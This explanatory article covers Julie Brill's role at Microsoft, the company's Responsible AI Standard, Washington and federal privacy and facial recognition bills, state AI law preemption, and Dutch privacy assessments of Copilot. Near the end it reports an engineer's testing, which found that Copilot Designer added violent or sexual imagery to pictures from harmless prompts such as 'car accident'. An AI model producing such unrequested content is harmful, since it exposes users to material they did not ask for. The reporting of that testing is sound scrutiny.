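# Julie Brill on Microsoft's Responsible AI Program and AI Regulation

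## Julie Brill's role and the program she spoke for

Julie Brill is an American lawyer who was a senior executive at Microsoft from 2017 to July 2025, and its chief privacy officer for most of that time. Earlier, she was a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. While she was at Microsoft, the company expanded its responsible AI program, a set of principles, internal rules, offices and reviews for building and releasing AI systems. In the same period, lawmakers in the United States and Europe made the first serious attempts to write AI laws. Brill spoke for Microsoft on both subjects, but she made fairly few statements on AI. Microsoft explained the program mainly through Brad Smith, its president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer.

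### Career and continuing tie to Microsoft

Brill began in state government, as an assistant attorney general for consumer protection and antitrust in Vermont, and then led the same work in North Carolina. When Microsoft announced her hiring in 2017, it said she had worked in state government for more than two decades. President Barack Obama nominated her to the FTC, the Senate confirmed her unanimously, and she served from 2010 to 2016. She then co-led the privacy and cybersecurity practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells for a little over a year.

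Microsoft hired her as a corporate vice president and deputy general counsel, reporting directly to Smith. Her responsibilities, according to the announcement, were privacy, telecommunications regulation, corporate standards, internet governance, accessibility rules and part of the company's online safety work. AI governance was not on the list, which means little because Microsoft had barely started on it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' biography *Julie Brill, AIGP* gives 2018 as the year she joined, but Microsoft's own announcement is the better source. Her largest early task was the company's worldwide adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Julie Brill* reports that she had a "span of control of 250" at Microsoft.

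Brill retired from Microsoft at the end of July 2025. Cari Benn, an 18-year Microsoft veteran and former assistant chief privacy officer, succeeded her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Taps Chief Privacy Officer From In-House Legal Team* (2025). Brill set up a consultancy, Brill Strategies, and announced Microsoft as its first client before she left the company. She is also an expert in residence at Harvard Law School, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Institute, and a board member of Ethyca, which sells data governance software. In March 2026 she became a national advisor to Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, a law and consulting firm, according to Consulting Magazine's *Manatt Hires Former FTC Commissioner Julie Brill* (2026).

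Brill was a Microsoft executive until August 2025, then became a consultant and named Microsoft as her first client. She now earns her living partly by advising companies on AI governance. Although she is a former regulator, these ties give her a stake in the subject, which matters for how to read her remarks but doesn't make them wrong.

### The principles and the rulebook

The program started in 2017, the year Brill arrived, when Microsoft set up the Aether Committee. This group of researchers, engineers and policy experts advised on responsible AI and helped draft the six principles that the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft then created the Office of Responsible AI to coordinate governance across the company. The office writes the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn the principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft launched the first version internally in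 the fall of 2019 and published version 2 in June 2022.

The principles are broad enough that few people would object to any of them. The table gives a shortened version of Microsoft's definition of each principle and the number of goals it has in version 2.

| Principle | What it asks for | Goals in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Systems treat all people equitably | 3 |
| Reliability and safety | Systems work well across conditions, including unplanned ones | 3 |
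| Privacy and security | Systems are secure and respect privacy by design | 2 |
| Inclusiveness | Systems engage everyone, whatever their abilities | 1 |
| Transparency | People correctly understand what systems can do | 3 |
| Accountability | People answer for systems and stay in control of them | 5 |

Each principle has goals, which are outcomes a team must secure. Each goal has requirements, which are the steps the team must take. Microsoft attaches tools and recommended practices to particular requirements.

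Accountability shows how this works. The first of its five goals, in the text that Microsoft (2022) published, is that teams assess every AI system with an impact assessment, a written study of what the system could do to people, organizations and society. Three requirements follow:

- The team completes the assessment early, typically while it is still defining what the product is for.
- Designated reviewers go through it, and the team needs their approval before development starts.
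- The team updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each new release stage.

The tool is a template from the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft has also made public along with a guide.

The same document covers other goals. Prompts in the template help the team determine whether its system is a "Sensitive Use". Microsoft's current criteria are a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. If the system is a Sensitive Use, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements. The team also records who will oversee the system once it is running and how its predictable failures would affect people.

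This is much more concrete than most corporate AI principles, but Microsoft still sets the rules, applies them and checks the result itself. Under several goals, the product team also defines its own "Responsible Release Criteria", the thresholds a system should meet before launch. If a system misses the threshold for human oversight, for example, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". That passage does not require the team to delay the launch. A strict reviewer could insist on a delay, but the outcome would depend on the reviewer's standing inside the company.

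Microsoft's own examples from 2022 are mixed. The company retired features of its Azure Face service that purported to infer emotions, gender and age from a face, partly because experts disagreed about what an "emotion" is. It also restricted access to Custom Neural Voice, a product that can imitate a real speaker, after a Sensitive Uses review. Both decisions meant giving up business. But in March 2020, when the first version of the Standard was already in use inside the company, an outside academic study revealed that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white ones. Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not dealt adequately with the diversity of speech.

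### Where privacy enters the AI rules

The privacy goals are almost empty, although Brill's job makes them the most obvious place to look for her influence. Under Goal PS1, AI systems must protect privacy "in accordance with the Microsoft Privacy Standard". The goal is one sentence long and has no requirements, tools or evaluation steps of its own. The security goal likewise refers teams to the Microsoft Security Policy, and the inclusiveness goal to the company's accessibility standards.

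The likely reason is that Microsoft already had rules in these areas and didn't want to duplicate them. The Privacy Standard has a separate governance structure, which Microsoft calls "hub and spoke". The hub is the legal and corporate affairs group, including the chief privacy officer, who is accountable for privacy governance. The spokes are the engineering and business groups that carry out the requirements. So when an AI team reached goal PS1 in 2022, it moved from Crampton's rules to privacy rules overseen by Brill's office.

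Before a system goes live, Microsoft's engineers submit it to a release assessment, describing the data it uses and the harms it might cause. At that stage, privacy specialists also help the Office of Responsible AI and the security team review sensitive uses and generative AI projects, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the company's IT organization applies the rules. The same account treats privacy as a separate "trust domain" with which the Office of Responsible AI works.

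This arrangement gave Brill's office a secure but narrow place in the AI rules. Its role covered what happens to personal data, while other goals covered whether a system was accurate, fair or fit for its purpose. The arrangement also means that outsiders can't learn from the Responsible AI Standard alone which privacy rules an AI team had to meet.

### Who ran what

Brill's official biographies differ on how much of the program was hers. Silicon Flatirons' *Julie Brill*, a speaker page from a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, lists responsible AI among the operations she "directs". A very similar biography, also titled *Julie Brill*, omits it and adds telecom, law enforcement and national security. The second page is probably later, because it gives a longer job title that includes "Safety" and mentions a seat on the advisory board of the IAPP's AI Governance Center,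 which IAPP dates to 2023–2024. Responsible AI may have moved out of her group, or somebody may have corrected a loose description.

The evidence for Crampton is much firmer. She has led the Office of Responsible AI since 2019, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton*, and was previously lead counsel to the Aether Committee, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*. She also did most of the work of explaining the program. Microsoft's blog published her reflections on it in May 2023, her update on the company's AI commitments that October, and a piece on global governance that she wrote with Smith in September 2024. She and Teresa Hutson wrote the company's second annual transparency report on responsible AI, issued in June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*. Brill's March 2024 post, by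 contrast, was about protecting Microsoft customers' data.

Brill did not claim to have run the program and, judging by the Standard, she had a part in Microsoft's AI work but did not run it. In a farewell message quoted by GeekWire, she listed responsible AI first among the policy issues she and her colleagues had "tackled" together. She gave her fullest description of the division of work in a June 2025 interview for Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft's Departing Privacy Chief Calls for Regulator Outreach*. She described working alongside the company's first chief responsible AI officer and engineering leaders, and expected other companies to form a similar "partnership". She thought that some privacy chiefs would run their company's AI work themselves, and that the others would still matter to it because AI depends on well-governed data.

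She had a larger part in AI policy outside the company. Manatt describes her as Microsoft's "Tech Ambassador", who led its global advocacy on AI among other subjects and oversaw its AI regulatory strategy. Manatt was promoting a new hire and may have inflated the titles, but its description fits the rest of the record. Brill was responsible for making much of the company's case to governments and for the privacy rules underlying the program. Crampton was responsible for the rules that engineers had to follow, so when Brill praised the program, she was mostly describing Crampton's work.

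### The Ethics and Society team

In March 2023 Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, whose job was to help designers apply the principles, as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported the closure, drawing on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left roughly seven, and on March 6, 2023 the company told them it was eliminating the team.

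The most damaging part is the recording, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team after the October cuts that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high." One former employee said the team had been needed because product staff would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team had also warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles. Employees said the company did not adopt their proposed remedies, such as blocking artists' names as prompts. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns.

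Microsoft did not deny the closure. It replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on the principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and thanked the team for its "trailblazing work". This is consistent with Montgomery telling staff in October that the work was moving into product groups. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, about the closure. Bryson thought Microsoft had sincerely wanted to be on the right side, but said its ethics effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center.

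Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and the Standard, but when its leaders most wanted speed, it lost a group that translated the rules for designers. Staff elsewhere in the company only partly make up for that loss, because people inside a product team report to the managers who want the product out. Neither article mentions Brill.

### The program in 2026

The program has since grown, and Microsoft has replaced the 2022 structure of the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" version with one chapter for the AI the company develops and, for the first time, another for the AI applications it buys from others and deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply at every layer, while scenario requirements apply only in specific cases,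 such as the most capable models, AI agents that act on a user's behalf, or chatbots to which users might become emotionally attached. Microsoft separated the two so that it can revise the scenario requirements quickly. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly. Scott is one of the two executives Montgomery described in 2022 as pressing for speed. Below the council, division leaders and a network of "responsible AI champions" apply the Standard in product groups, and a board committee receives regular briefings.

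From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. The Sensitive Uses team has processed just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in that year. More than 30 percent of the year's sensitive cases involved agents or similar autonomy. These numbers show that teams use the process, but they don't measure how often a review stopped a launch or forced a change, which a skeptic of self-governance would want to know.

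Outside bodies now do some of the checking. Microsoft has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let government experts test its models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) also reports certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. An auditor can withhold a certificate, but has much less power than Brill had as an FTC commissioner, when she could vote to take a company to court.

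## Facial recognition and privacy bills in the United States

In January 2019 Brill went to Olympia, the capital of Microsoft's home state of Washington, to support Senator Reuven Carlyle's Washington Privacy Act, which also regulated facial recognition. The bill covered companies that held personal information on more than 100,000 customers in the state. They would have to let people see, correct and delete their data, and regularly assess the risks of using it. According to GeekWire, Brill told a Senate committee that the bill took "the best provisions from European law, from California's law" and some federal laws. She hoped it would influence privacy law across the country.

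Brill later singled out a facial recognition clause that required suppliers of the technology to open it to independent tests for inaccuracy, discrimination and unfair bias. In Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act*, a post she wrote in April 2019, she compared this requirement with the safety tests that makers of cars, aircraft and drugs have to allow.

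### The ACLU's alternative

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted a rival bill, also bipartisan, that would have banned state and local governments from using facial recognition until they met certain conditions. One condition was a report from the state attorney general certifying that the systems in use were equally accurate for people of different races, skin tones, ethnicities, genders and ages, according to a Wired story by Tom Simonite that the privacy blogger Dissent (2019) excerpted in *Microsoft Wants Rules for Facial Recognition*. Groups representing immigrants, Muslims and criminal defense attorneys backed the bill.

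Microsoft lobbied against the bill. According to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, one of the company's attorneys told a committee that it would block positive government uses of the technology, and a representative of the state's sheriffs and police chiefs agreed. The article doesn't name the attorney, so there is no good reason to attribute the remark to Brill. Smith had already declined to support a moratorium on police use when Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, asked him about it in Davos that January.

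The ACLU opposed Microsoft's preferred bill in turn. Shankar Narayan, who ran the technology and liberty project at the ACLU of Washington, thought public notices would do nothing to curb the technology and the authorities would use the bill's emergency exception as a loophole. He expected the bill to lead to a world where "face surveillance is ubiquitous and the norm."

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should carry the burden of proof. The ACLU's bill barred agencies from using a system until the attorney general had vouched for it, while the bill Brill supported allowed a system to be used as outsiders looked for its faults. The racial gap in speech-to-text systems gives the ACLU some support, since outsiders exposed it only after the systems were released. But equal accuracy would not have answered Narayan's deeper objection, because a system that recognizes everybody equally well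 is also a better surveillance tool.

### The House vote that never came

The Washington Privacy Act passed the state Senate by 46 votes to 1, but the House never voted on it. In her April post, Brill called this "a missed opportunity" and criticized the versions House members had drafted in response. She wrote that their provisions would have "effectively banned" facial recognition in many circumstances, such as an imminent terrorist threat that left no time to get a court order.

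Her main argument was that Washington, which had no broad privacy law, should pass basic protections first and strengthen them in later sessions. She admitted that the bill didn't address every problem with facial recognition and that some uses needed more discussion, but she didn't want to delay basic safeguards for that discussion. This is a good argument for a right to delete your data, because people are better off with that right than without it. It is weaker for facial recognition, because a permissive law could help agencies build systems that a later legislature would find hard to remove.

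### The 2020 version

Brill tried again in January 2020 with Microsoft's *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy*. The new bill was stricter about data: companies could collect only the minimum they needed for a stated purpose and could not reuse it for a different one. She picked out four of its rules on companies' use of facial recognition:

- Suppliers must build the technology so that outside researchers can test its accuracy and check it for bias, and must act when undisclosed problems come to light.
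- Companies need people's meaningful permission, by default, before adding their images to a facial recognition database.
- Companies must post a clear notice in any public place where they use the technology.
- Humans must verify the results and take part in the decision when something critical is at stake, such as a mortgage or a job.

Her summary doesn't include an accuracy threshold for systems or a deadline for suppliers to fix faults.

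She also backed a separate bill by Senator Joe Nguyen on government use of facial recognition. As she described it, agencies could use the technology in public places only for serious crimes, with a search warrant, or in a genuine emergency such as a kidnapping. Police would have to tell defendants when they had used it in a case against them.

Brill put the facial recognition rules under a heading about preventing a "race to the bottom", Smith's phrase from a speech and campaign he had begun in December 2018. The argument is that a company that turns down risky customers loses them to a less careful competitor unless the law holds both to the same rules. This is a real problem that a company can't solve alone. But the argument is also convenient for a large supplier that already has compliance staff, and it doesn't establish how strict the common rules should be. The ACLU's bill would also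 have prevented a race to the bottom, at least for sales to state and local government.

### The law that passed

The privacy bill failed again. This time both chambers passed a version, but their negotiators could not agree on a final text, so its rules on notice and consent for companies did not become law. Nguyen's bill, SB 6280, which covers public agencies, did pass, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it at the end of March 2020.

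That law requires agencies to report regularly on their use of facial recognition and to test the software for fairness and accuracy, GeekWire reported. Police need a warrant to use it in investigations, except in an emergency. A human has to review any result that an agency uses for a decision with "legal effects", such as one on housing, insurance or employment. It was the first statewide law specifically on facial recognition, and Smith called it "an early and important model".

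Microsoft sells facial recognition software and was a key lobbyist for the bill. Nguyen, its sponsor, also worked for Microsoft. Washington's legislators serve part-time and many have other jobs, but few of them write rules for a product their employer sells. The company's only response on record is that Smith mentioned Nguyen's job in his post celebrating the law. Input, a technology site, complained that he did so only late in the text. Brill's January post endorsed Nguyen's bill by name and didn't mention his job.

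Critics also objected to the law's contents. Jennifer Lee, who by then led the ACLU of Washington's technology project, said the law had "no enforcement mechanism", so nothing would happen to an agency that ignored it. She thought agencies could easily get around the requirement for "meaningful human review" because the law defined the term so loosely. Lee still wanted a moratorium so that the communities most exposed to the technology could decide whether the state should use it "at all". Her point about enforcement is the most serious, particularly because Brill had written a year earlier that "Any law is only as strong as its enforcement."

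Microsoft soon went further than the Washington law it had lobbied for, restricting uses that the law allows. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. In 2022, it also began requiring new customers to apply for access to Azure Face's facial recognition functions. But these limits are self-governance, so they apply only to Microsoft's products, and Microsoft can withdraw them.

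### What Brill asked of Congress

While the Washington bills were going back and forth, Brill testified twice to the US Senate Commerce Committee about a federal privacy law. Brill (2019), in *Written Testimony of Julie Brill*, set out four principles for it:

- Companies tell people clearly what they collect and how they use and share it.
- People can see, correct, delete and move their data.
- Companies collect only what they reasonably need, and keep written assessments of their data use that a regulator can ask to see.
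- A strong central regulator such as the FTC writes rules and enforces the law, alongside state attorneys general.

She also wanted data brokers to register with the federal regulator. These companies trade in personal information, and most consumers have never heard of them.

The FTC, Brill's former agency, had about 40 people working on privacy, and at the hearing on December 4, 2019, Brill said it needed about 500. In a written answer afterward, she calculated that Ireland had one privacy regulator for every 28,000 people and the United States one for every 8.25 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Data Privacy* (2023), the printed record of the hearing. She wanted the FTC to be able to fine companies for a first violation and to write rules under all of the new law. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting FTC chair who was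 representing an industry coalition, also supported fines for first violations but preferred narrower rulemaking powers.

Brill deserves some credit for asking, as a company executive, for a bigger regulator with power to fine, but Microsoft had less to lose than others. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Supports Narrow Consumer Right to Sue in Privacy Bill* (2019) pointed out that the company depended less on consumer data than Google and Facebook did. Brill's advice sometimes matched that position. She warned the senators several times that a law focused on data shared with third parties would favor very large firms that can do all their advertising in-house. She wanted the law to cover what those firms did internally as well. Her point is reasonable, and such a law would also have put more of the burden on Microsoft's competitors.

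### AI at the two hearings

Brill told the senators very little about AI. Her written testimony in 2019 mentions it once, as a technology that "holds great promise", and does not discuss automated decisions. In her spoken opening, she added that AI's opportunities depend on collecting and analyzing data on a new scale, which has "profound implications for privacy". When Senator John Thune asked whether people should have more information and choice about the algorithms that select what they see online, two other witnesses said yes, while Brill called the issue very important and said she looked forward to discussing it.

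Brill agreed that facial recognition involves sensitive data, and told Senator Cory Gardner at a hearing that Microsoft had called for legislation that would let people consent to it. When he pressed her, she narrowed this to consent "in appropriate circumstances". Gardner then asked whether Microsoft was still working on facial recognition in China. Brill said she was not aware of any such work, but offered to check and get back to him. She added that the company looked at the likely uses of its products and refused sales that raised human rights concerns. The written answers printed with the hearing include none to Gardner.

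She returned in September 2020, formally as a former FTC commissioner, but she was still Microsoft's chief privacy officer and drew on the company's views throughout. In *Written Testimony of Julie Brill*, Brill (2020) repeated the four principles and added arguments from that year. She wrote that without a national law, organizations did not know how to use health data responsibly against COVID-19. She also argued that the law needed civil rights protections because communities of color, which the disease had hit hardest, had reason to fear misuse of such data. Finally, she thought American companies would compete better abroad under a law compatible with Europe's.

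Brill's 2020 testimony doesn't mention AI or automated decisions, although the subject was already before the committee. *Federal Privacy Law Efforts Move Forward in Congress* noted that month that a Senate privacy bill had expanded to cover algorithms powered by AI. Brill couldn't have been expected to foresee ChatGPT, but Microsoft had adopted its six AI principles two years earlier, and she didn't ask Congress to turn any of them into law for AI systems.

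### The right to sue

In 2019 the two parties were divided over whether consumers should be able to sue companies themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed a bill that would let them. Brill took a middle position. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked her about injunctions, which are court orders that make a company stop doing something, she said it was important for individuals to be able to obtain them. She also wanted companies to have an internal appeals process for people who were unhappy with the answer to a request about their data.

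Brill did not extend this to damages. She told Senator Dan Sullivan that many businesses would be facing privacy rules for the first time and needed guidance "before we throw them into court right away with large potential damages." She said small firms would suffer most. She described to Senator Marsha Blackburn redress targeted at what consumers "actually need", with the FTC and the states doing the rest of the enforcement.

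Laura Moy, a law professor at Georgetown, gave the best evidence against relying so heavily on regulators. She pointed out that the FTC had brought only 31 cases in more than 20 years under the federal law on children's online privacy, and that some companies had broken that law for years before the agency acted. Brill's answer was the 500 extra staff, which only Congress could provide. An injunction could stop a company from misusing a person's data, but it would not compensate them for harm already done, and few people would hire a lawyer to get one. Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, suggested a compromise that Brill did not take up. It would allow private suits only for the most important harms, with limits such as reduced damages or a chance for companies to fix the problem first.

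### State laws, from privacy to AI

The parties also disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Cantwell's bill would have let states pass stricter laws, while a draft by the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, would have replaced state laws with a national standard.

Brill avoided taking a side on whether a federal privacy law should preempt state laws. She applauded the states for acting but warned that 50 conflicting laws could become a problem, less for Microsoft than for its smaller customers. In a written answer, she said that state attorneys general should continue to enforce any state laws that survived, "should the Federal law be preemptive." The transcript also attributes to her a statement that California's ban on local privacy laws showed the need for a uniform standard, but the senator had asked Ohlhausen, so the words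 may not be Brill's. Preemption was a main point of dispute at the September 2020 hearing, where California's attorney general clashed with former FTC chairs, according to Orrick's *California AG, former FTC chairs argue about federal privacy law preemption* (2020). In her written testimony for that hearing, Brill did not mention preemption and praised both Wicker's and Cantwell's bills.

Brill was still noncommittal about preemption in June 2025, when the debate had moved to AI. In her interview with Bloomberg Law shortly before she retired, she said it would be "interesting to see" what came of the discussions in Washington, DC. Meanwhile, she expected states to move forward on AI as they had on data breaches and privacy, but she didn't say whether she welcomed this.

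So far she has been right. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress tried again that November to block enforcement of state AI laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

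Brill's former agency, the FTC, has joined the federal effort. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). So federal pressure may have some effect even without a statute.

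As of early December 2026, still no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws. The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan, whose party will control the House from January, called for "floor preemption", which would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Cantwell wanted something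 close to this for privacy in 2019.

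## What Brill promised about Copilot, and what outsiders found

Brill's two main texts on AI are blog posts about Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants. Consumers can use a free version on the web and in Windows. Organizations can pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and draws on the organization's documents and emails.

The first post, Microsoft's *Enhancing trust and protecting privacy in the AI era* (December 2023), covers security, transparency, user control and legal compliance. Brill described encryption and other safeguards, and wrote that security and privacy were part of the Responsible AI Standard. She said Copilot would make clear to people that they were dealing with AI and would link its answers to the source web pages or documents. Account holders could see and delete their personal data and conversation history on the Privacy Dashboard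 website. She also wrote, without qualification, that Microsoft was "compliant today with data protection laws in all jurisdictions where we operate."

In her second post, from March 2024, Brill made seven commitments to businesses and public bodies that use Copilot or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers build on OpenAI's models. Customers probably cared most about the promise that Microsoft would not train foundation models, the large general models behind such products, on their data without permission. She also said that OpenAI would not get the data.

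### What backs each promise

How reliable a promise in a blog post is depends largely on what makes the company keep it, so the table sorts the main promises in the two posts by what mainly backs them.

| Promise | Post | Main backing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft keeps an organization's data private | March 2024 | Contract |
| The organization controls how Microsoft uses its data | March 2024 | Contract |
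| Microsoft doesn't share the data without permission | March 2024 | Contract |
| Microsoft doesn't train foundation models on the data without permission | March 2024 | Contract |
| Products comply with data protection law | Both | Law |
| People can see and delete their own data | December 2023 | Law in some places, company policy elsewhere |
| Security and privacy are part of the design | Both | Internal rules |
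| Copilot discloses that it is AI and links to sources | December 2023 | Internal rules at most |
| Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see | March 2024 | Statement about the product |
| Microsoft will stay open about its practices | March 2024 | Statement alone |

Brill's strongest promises are the contractual ones. She pointed to the Data Protection Addendum and the Product Terms, which are part of a customer's contract, and to the Privacy Statement, which is a public notice. She also repeated an earlier promise that if somebody sues a business customer for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, Microsoft will defend the case and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer used the product's own filters.

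In an FAQ about the March post, Microsoft said there were "no new changes" in how it protected customers' data. Brill was therefore restating existing protections in plain words, which makes the commitments more reliable but less of a concession.

The same FAQ bases "your organization's data" on a definition in the Product Terms, which covers everything a customer provides to the service, including prompts, and the answers Copilot generates. The definition does not cover diagnostic data, the records Microsoft's software makes of how people use it. The seven commitments apply only to organizations, so the FAQ refers consumers to a separate page.

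The promises lower in the table depend more on trust, because Microsoft can rewrite its internal rules and no customer can enforce them. The promise about permissions depends instead on how carefully the customer has set them. If an organization lets people open files they shouldn't see, Copilot can find those files for them much faster than they could themselves. Microsoft advises customers to look for such "oversharing".

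Of the six principles, both posts mainly cover privacy and security, with transparency second. Brill mentioned fairness and accountability only in a list of subjects that other Microsoft documents cover, and she did not mention inclusiveness. She touched on reliability when she wrote that links to sources would help people judge an answer, but she did not promise in either post that the answers would be accurate. One would expect these priorities from a chief privacy officer, but they make the posts a poor guide to the whole program.

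### The Dutch assessments

The most thorough outside check of these promises came from the Netherlands. SURF is an IT cooperative that buys software for Dutch universities and other educational institutions. SLM, a unit of the justice ministry, deals with large suppliers for the central government. In 2024 they examined Microsoft 365 Copilot in a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks under the General Data Protection Regulation. The consultancy Privacy Company did much of the work. SURF's team had ten employees, according to a talk by two of its members, *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025). The team does its research independently and always publishes the result, but its advice isn't binding.

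SURF published the assessment in December 2024. Computable reported that it ran to 213 pages and found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. The assessment covered use by employees and adult students, according to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

SLM's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to Dutch government bodies, attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's failure to explain what it did with personal data. People could not fully exercise their right to see their data. Organizations could not ensure that personal data was accurate and had too little control over the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service. SLM had contacted the company repeatedly and suggested remedies, but received no concrete commitments. It concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, although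 small pilots could continue. SURF told institutions to refuse access, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025).

This is the best evidence against any claim in Brill's posts, because she had written that the products complied. But SURF and SLM represent customers and can't fine anyone, so their assessment isn't a ruling. Microsoft has always maintained that Copilot can be used lawfully. Some Dutch officials also found the advice too broad. IBD (2025), the security service for Dutch municipalities, narrowed one of the assessment's warnings to personal data, noting that a council could safely use Copilot to write about a local event.

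Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, replied to SLM in a letter with commitments for April 4, 2025. It dealt with four concerns:

- Microsoft would keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs.
- It would provide a guide to the files people receive when they ask for their data.
- It would give SLM more detailed categories of the service data it collected, with the purpose of each.
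- It would discuss ways for customers to check the accuracy of personal data in Copilot's answers.

The first three problems mostly concern data that the seven commitments leave out, and the fourth concerns accuracy, which Brill had not promised. Microsoft could have kept nearly every promise in the March post and still had all four problems, because only the promise to comply with the law covered them.

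In the post *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz, Microsoft's Dutch public sector lead, wrote that the company had addressed all four concerns before the deadline. She said Microsoft and its customers shared responsibility for accuracy, and that customers had to teach their staff that Copilot only predicts text.

The assessors checked again and published an update in September 2025. According to PPC Land, they intercepted Copilot's network traffic and recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports on how people use the software. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, all of which linked to the same article in the test files. Brill had said people could check Copilot's answers through its links to sources, but they would have found this error only by opening more than one link.

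Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports no high risks, two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month retention period, which Microsoft had offered as a remedy a few months earlier. The low ratings depended on institutions taking precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended caution instead.

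*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (de Ranitz, 2026) reports that another reassessment left that advice unchanged and that both medium risks remained. Microsoft says Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so they must review what it writes. It also says 18 months is no longer than necessary. In September 2026 the University of Twente announced a pilot for 250 employees, according to *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026).

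SURF's small team got Microsoft to explain and change its practices, and Microsoft said the measures would benefit all its commercial customers. SURF had this influence because its members are Microsoft customers and because it published its findings.

### The Copilot Designer complaint

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tried to change Copilot Designer from inside the company. He began testing the tool, which uses OpenAI's technology to make pictures from written prompts, in November 2023. He found that it could add violent or sexual content to pictures made from harmless prompts. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* quotes his letter, which gives the prompt "car accident" as one example.

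Jones reported the problem to the Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). He said that Microsoft did not address his concerns and later asked him to take down an open letter about them. On March 6, 2024, he wrote to the company's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. He wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards and that the company had "refused that recommendation", according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2024).

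Microsoft replied that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such problems, according to The Durango Herald. This is a weak answer to a man who had already reported the problem internally. CNBC repeated his tests successfully, which confirms that the tool could produce such images, but neither his tests nor CNBC's show how often it did.

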